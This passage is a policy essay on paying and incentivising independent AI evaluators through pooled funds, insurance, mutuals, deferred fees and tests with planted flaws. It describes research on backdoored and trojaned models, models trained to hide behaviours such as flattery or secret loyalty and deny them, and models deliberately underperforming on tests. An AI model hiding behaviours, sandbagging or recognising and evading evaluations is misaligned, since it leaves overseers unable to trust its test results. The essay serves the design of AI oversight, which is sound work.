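- A protected reserve covers repeat tests, responses to incidents, and retesting after a developer fixes a flaw.
- Grants for shared methods and new entrants cover training, proficiency tests and reusable tools.
- Public reporting covers summaries of what evaluators find across many systems.
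- Administration covers security, appeals and the fund's own audits.

Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto work paid for by the reserve. This matters because back-checks are easy to cut when money is short, and nobody under inspection would complain about the cut.

Kalkar and colleagues point to two American precedents for the fees. Public companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and drug companies have helped pay for the government's review of their products since 1992. But public companies still choose their own auditors, and government staff review the drugs, so these precedents support compulsory fees more than they support an administrator that assigns private inspectors. The Gujarat experiment is a closer precedent for such an administrator, though it did not test compulsory fees.

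All four authors belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation and could benefit from such a fund. They acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet.

### A fund set at 0.05 per cent of capital spending

A simpler plan, which Tech Policy Press published in 2025, would have each developer contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Leading companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would pay between $9.5 million and $50 million. The plan compares this to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

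The fund would grow automatically with the industry. But capital spending is a poor measure of how much testing a developer needs. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company could pay very little, because rent is not capital spending. Kalkar and colleagues suggest basing the fee on the work involved, which avoids this problem. But if a developer owes more whenever it reports a major change to a model, it has a reason to call the change minor.

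The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. An independent non-profit would then run the fund and take advice from industry and civil society. This could start without a new law, but a developer that disliked a report could stop contributing. If five companies paid $30 million each and one left, the fund would lose a fifth of its income.

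A company can voluntarily fund its own overseer with money it cannot take back. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, by putting an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust. But Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

### Who influences the administrator

A pooled fund gives its administrator much of the power that developers have now. If every job comes through a single administrator, losing its favour could put an evaluator out of business.

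Developers might therefore try to influence the administrator instead of the evaluators. The compulsory fund is better protected against this, because companies could not withhold their fees or sit on its governing body. The voluntary fund gives them a formal advisory role and lets them leave. Politicians could still pressure a compulsory fund through the public body that approves its budget.

Hiding the findings from the administrator helps only until they become public, and angry developers would also tell the administrator about embarrassing results. An administrator that wanted to avoid complaints could then prefer IVOs that cause little trouble, even if no developer asked it to.

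### Checklists, scarce experts and trade secrets

Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluation could shrink into "streamlined checklists", but their own payment rule could contribute to this. The administrator accepts the work if certified evaluators have carried out the approved plan and justified any changes. Suppose an IVO notices strange behaviour that would cost $50,000 to investigate. It can ignore the behaviour, complete the plan and receive its full fee, but if it investigates, it has to pay for the work itself or ask for a bigger budget. The administrator could reduce this problem by setting aside part of each budget for unplanned tests.

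Expertise is a harder constraint, because few people are qualified to evaluate models and many of them already work for developers or for the evaluators that developers hire. An administrator may find that only three IVOs can test a model for biological risks and that two of them have conflicts of interest. It would then have no more choice than the developer had. Grants for new entrants should help, but training people takes time.

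The Tech Policy Press plan would rotate evaluators after a set period so that they do not come to depend on one company. But each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems and needs access to its secrets.

A fund may be slow too. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, on average. If choosing an IVO took six weeks, the IVO would barely have started work when the next model came out. The administrator could choose evaluators for a year at a time, but they would then become more familiar with the developer.

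To protect confidential information, Kalkar and colleagues propose security checks on evaluators, controlled environments that restrict copying, and penalties for leaks. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If a company still withheld information, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass by withholding evidence.

Some of the technology already exists. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) examined a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without seeing its weights or showing Google the questions. After both sides approved the code, AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model weights went into a secure computing environment, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. This method suits a fixed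 list of questions better than red-teaming, where the tester has to improvise.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

An IVO paid from a fund loses little if it wrongly clears a dangerous model, unless someone later proves that its work was poor. Gabriel Weil, a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues in AI Frontiers that insurers should do the checking because they would have to pay for the harm if they were wrong. Under his proposal, the law would require developers to carry liability insurance. Before setting the premium, an insurer would assess the developer's safety or hire an independent evaluator to do it.

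Suppose a developer causes $50 million of insured harm in an average year. An insurer that underestimates this and charges $35 million loses $15 million a year. One that overestimates it and charges $80 million loses the customer to a competitor. An insurer that judges the risk correctly can charge $55 million and make a profit. Both kinds of error cost the insurer money, whereas an evaluator paid by its client mainly has to worry about displeasing that client.

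The insurer also has a reason to keep monitoring the developer after it signs the contract. It can make cover conditional on the developer fixing a flaw, and charge more when the developer's systems are hard to inspect. Policies would usually last a year, and a major change, such as training a much more capable model, would trigger a new assessment.

Insurers have improved safety in this way before. In 1894 fire insurers backed the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they paid when faulty wiring burned buildings down. American car insurers fund crash-safety ratings for similar reasons. Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories, and Weil argues that this works despite the apparent conflict of interest because buyers want products that won't hurt them. AI can harm people who never bought it, so pressure from customers is a weaker check.

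Developers would still choose their insurer, and they would prefer the cheapest, which is often the one that has most underestimated the risk. That insurer soon discovers its mistake if claims are common, but if a serious claim comes once in 30 years, it can undercut more careful insurers for decades.

Having money at risk does not guarantee good judgement either. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, notes that in the 2008 crisis insurers lost heavily on financial products they did not understand, and some needed government bailouts. Some insurance businesses also risk none of their own capital. A managing general agent, the kind of firm considered in *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, sells policies but finds another company to pay the claims. A law would have to require whoever assesses the developer to bear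 a share of the loss.

### An evaluator that pays when it misses something

A commenter in an older forum discussion, *Would more model evals teams be good*, applied the same principle directly to evaluators, proposing that a developer pay an evaluator a fee and receive a much larger sum if the evaluator misses a problem.

Suppose the fee is $1 million and the payout is $10 million. If an extra $500,000 of careful testing cuts the chance of a payout from 15 to 5 per cent, it saves the evaluator $1 million on average, so the testing is worthwhile. But an evaluator with only $3 million can't lose more than that, so the same testing would save it only $300,000 on average, and it would do better to skip the testing.

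The payout also has to be smaller than the developer's own loss from a public failure. If a failure cost the developer $4 million and the evaluator paid the developer $10 million, the developer would profit and so have a reason to hide flaws from the evaluator.

### Losses too large, too obscure or too new to insure

An insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose an insurer has $5 billion in capital, and a developer's model carries a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million of harm and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion.

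| Risk | Average yearly harm | Average yearly loss to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of $500 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 0.1% chance of $1 trillion | $1 billion | $5 million |

The second risk is 100 times worse for society, but the insurer has twice as much reason to look for the first. Weil accepts this limit and says an insurer has no more at stake in extreme risks than a paid auditor does. He therefore wants public oversight of those risks, and he wants insurers to be required to disclose their assessments and to be liable for false ones. He also argues that many precautions, such as better containment during testing, reduce both ordinary and catastrophic harm. That is plausible for containment, but an insurer has little reason to pay for a precaution that only prevents catastrophes.

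Developers already struggle to buy enough cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG and two other insurers sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Any law requiring cover would have to keep the amount within what the market can supply, because otherwise no developer could comply.

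Insurers also pay for legal liability, which can be much smaller than the harm. If investigators trace only one in five AI-assisted frauds to the model that helped, the insurer bears at most a fifth of the cost. It may even prefer that nobody finds the cause. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some cyber insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout thinks disclosure rules and clearer liability would help. Those measures would do little about a harm that leaves no trace of the model involved.

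Insurers have few past losses from which to price AI risk, though Trout and Weil both think sceptics exaggerate this problem. Insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had much experience of accidents. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. AI models are also cheaper to stress-test than reactors. Even if insurers cannot tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, premiums that rise with the scale of deployment would discourage some risky activity.

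However, AI changes much faster than reactors do, so last year's losses may be of little use in predicting next year's. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is less hopeful about the comparison with cyber insurance, a market that took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify customers' security. Insurers of companies that use AI often cannot see which models those companies run or whether their safeguards exist, so they would still need good evaluators.

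The small number of leading developers also makes them riskier to insure. Another version of *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* gives the example of flood policies that each cost £100 and carry a 10 per cent chance of a £600 claim. An insurer with ten policies has a 26 per cent chance of paying out more than it collects. With 100 policies, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. An insurer of leading AI developers would have fewer than ten customers, and a newly discovered jailbreak could cause claims against several of them at once.

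### Developers insuring one another

Trout favours a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its policyholders own. Developers would pay premiums according to their risk and share one another's losses. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), a proposal that Trout co-wrote, adds that members would review one another's incidents and pool their safety research.

Members of a mutual understand the technology and would have a reason to object if a rival took reckless risks. But they might also agree on lenient standards that save them all money, and they would be reluctant to share secrets with competitors. Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance, but did the research before joining it.

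A mutual still couldn't pay for a disaster that bankrupted its members. Trout (2024) earlier proposed that the government cover AI disasters and charge developers according to the risk they create, but concedes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. Investors could take on some large losses through catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests. They would earn a high return for bearing the loss if a disaster happened. But if they priced the bonds carelessly, the premium would be a poor measure of safety.

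### Repeating the work

Gujarat's auditors earned more when their pollution readings matched those from a back-check. A client could pay AI evaluators the same way for tests that produce a number, such as the share of laboratory questions a model answers correctly.

The overlap between two red-teamers' findings can help estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second has found half of the flaws the first found. If the second also found half of all the flaws, there are 20 in total. Together they have found 16, so about four remain.

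This method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both red-teamers will find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of undiscovered flaws too low. The method also fails if they share notes, so a client that pays for agreement has to prevent them from communicating.

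### Tests with planted flaws

A client can measure an evaluator's accuracy more directly by planting flaws in a model and counting how many the evaluator finds. Kalkar and colleagues recommend similar tests, based on the proficiency tests that forensic laboratories use. Where possible, the tests would be part of an evaluator's routine work, so it would not know which cases were simulated.

AI researchers have tried this on a large scale, mainly to test software. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence programme that produced 19,264 models. About half contained a trojan, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Competing teams submitted detection software, which the organisers ran on models that the teams could not see.

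False positives were a major problem because the software often mistook a model's ordinary errors for a trojan. Some models had also developed trojan-like weaknesses on their own, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. An evaluator that reports a flaw nobody planted may therefore have found a real one.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted subtler flaws. They trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool.

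The investigator's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the flaw. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. A client that always planted flaws the same way could end up paying for skill at finding only that kind.

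Clients also have to check that a planted flaw works, because it would be unfair to dock an evaluator's pay for missing one that hardly ever appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed the planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model did.

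### Ten planted flaws and 18 suspicions

AuditBench counted an attempt as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. That is reasonable for comparing research tools, but an evaluator paid on the same basis would include every wild guess. A client can discourage this by deducting pay for each false report.

In this invented example, a client plants ten flaws and pays the evaluator a fixed fee plus a $10,000 bonus for each one it finds. The evaluator ends up with 18 suspicions. It correctly judges that four have a 95 per cent chance of being planted flaws, four have a 60 per cent chance and ten have a 20 per cent chance.

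If the deduction is D, reporting a suspicion that has probability p of being correct earns 10,000p − D(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is greater than D/(10,000 + D). The table shows the average results.

| Deduction | Lowest chance worth reporting | Reports | Planted flaws found | False reports | Bonus after deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Any | 18 | 8.2 | 9.8 | $82,000 |
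| $5,000 | 33% | 8 | 6.2 | 1.8 | $53,000 |
| $40,000 | 80% | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 | $30,000 |
| $200,000 | 95.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

With no deduction, more than half of the reports are false. A $5,000 deduction removes most of the false reports, but about two real flaws also go unreported. With a $200,000 deduction, the evaluator reports nothing, even when it is almost sure that a flaw is real.

The best deduction depends on what each mistake costs the client. If finding a flaw is worth $1 million and checking a false report costs $50,000, the client should want to hear any suspicion that has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being right. The deduction should then be a twentieth of the bonus, or $500. If a false report could lead a regulator to halt a release, the deduction should be much larger.

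A client could also ask the evaluator to state how likely each suspicion is to be real, and deduct $10,000 times the square of the error, which is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the suspicion is real, 0 if not). Meteorologists score rain forecasts the same way. If a suspicion has a 60 per cent chance of being real, saying "60 per cent" costs the evaluator $2,400 on average, claiming to be certain costs $4,000, and leaving it out, which counts as zero, costs $6,000. The evaluator therefore earns the most by giving its honest estimate, and the client can use the estimates to decide which suspicions to pursue.

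Ten planted flaws are too few to judge an evaluator reliably. An evaluator that finds 60 per cent of planted flaws on average has a 17 per cent chance of finding four or fewer out of ten. A client should therefore combine scores from several evaluations before paying a large bonus or dropping an evaluator.

It should also include models with no planted flaw. The AI auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) was told that a model might have one hidden behaviour or none. It was also told to commit to the most likely behaviour even on weak evidence, which would be bad advice for an evaluator that must pay for its false reports.

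Deciding that a report is false can be difficult. In an experiment listed in FAR.AI's *Model Evaluation*, common methods could not consistently tell whether a model was deliberately underperforming or just bad at the task. A client should take money back only when it can show the report is wrong, and should pay the same bonus for a real flaw as for a planted one. Otherwise the evaluator has a reason to ignore the flaws that matter most.

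### Flaws that nobody can plant

Some flaws are too dangerous to plant as a test of whether an evaluator notices them. A client should not teach a powerful model to build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, because someone could steal the model or release it by mistake. The client could instead plant a harmless substitute, such as a secret recipe for an imaginary chemical, but finding it may not require the skills needed to find the real danger.

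Nobody can plant a kind of flaw they have not thought of. Some problems appear only when many systems interact, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and others lie in the company itself. A client could plant an inconsistent entry in a security log to test an auditor, but it cannot easily simulate a manager who has spent years hiding problems from colleagues.

An evaluator may also learn to recognise the plants. When the TrojAI organisers planted trojans in models that someone else had already trained, the weights changed very little, which made detection easier in some ways, presumably because the models were otherwise so similar. The forum discussion of evaluators describes simpler clues. If everyone knows that a developer has just finished training a major model, the evaluator can guess that one of this week's models is the real one. An unusual technical feature could also reveal which one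 it is.

An evaluator that recognised every planted flaw could earn the full bonus without finding any real ones. To make this harder, the client could vary how it plants flaws, keep the list of them secret, and give the clean models some harmless extra training so that they also show signs of alteration. This costs money, but much less than training a second large model.

The developer probably has to help, since planting a flaw means changing its model. But a developer that chose the flaws could plant easy ones for a lenient evaluator and hard ones for a strict one. An administrator could choose the flaws instead, and the developer could install them under supervision.

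### Fees that arrive later

Deferred fees reward an evaluator for finding real flaws, including kinds that nobody could plant as a test. The client holds back part of the payment for, say, two years, and releases it only if no serious flaw comes to light that the evaluator should have found. Medicare's auditors also wait for their fees, but only until early appeals show whether their findings were wrong, whereas missed flaws can take much longer to appear.

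Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and another month of testing would cost $100,000 and have a 40 per cent chance of finding it. If the evaluator misses the flaw, it has a 50 per cent chance of surfacing within two years. The extra month therefore cuts the risk of losing the deferred fee by 20 percentage points, and pays for itself only if that fee is more than $500,000.

A small non-profit would struggle to wait two years for that much money. A pooled fund could lend it some of the fee, but would have to recover the money if the evaluator failed. Deferring payment also encourages vague warnings, because an evaluator that calls everything potentially dangerous can always say it predicted the problem. The client would need to count only specific warnings and deduct for false ones.

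Someone has to decide whether the evaluator should have found the flaw, given the time and access it had. That should not be the developer, especially if the developer keeps the fee when the evaluator forfeits it. The forfeited fee could instead go to the fund's reserve for repeat tests.
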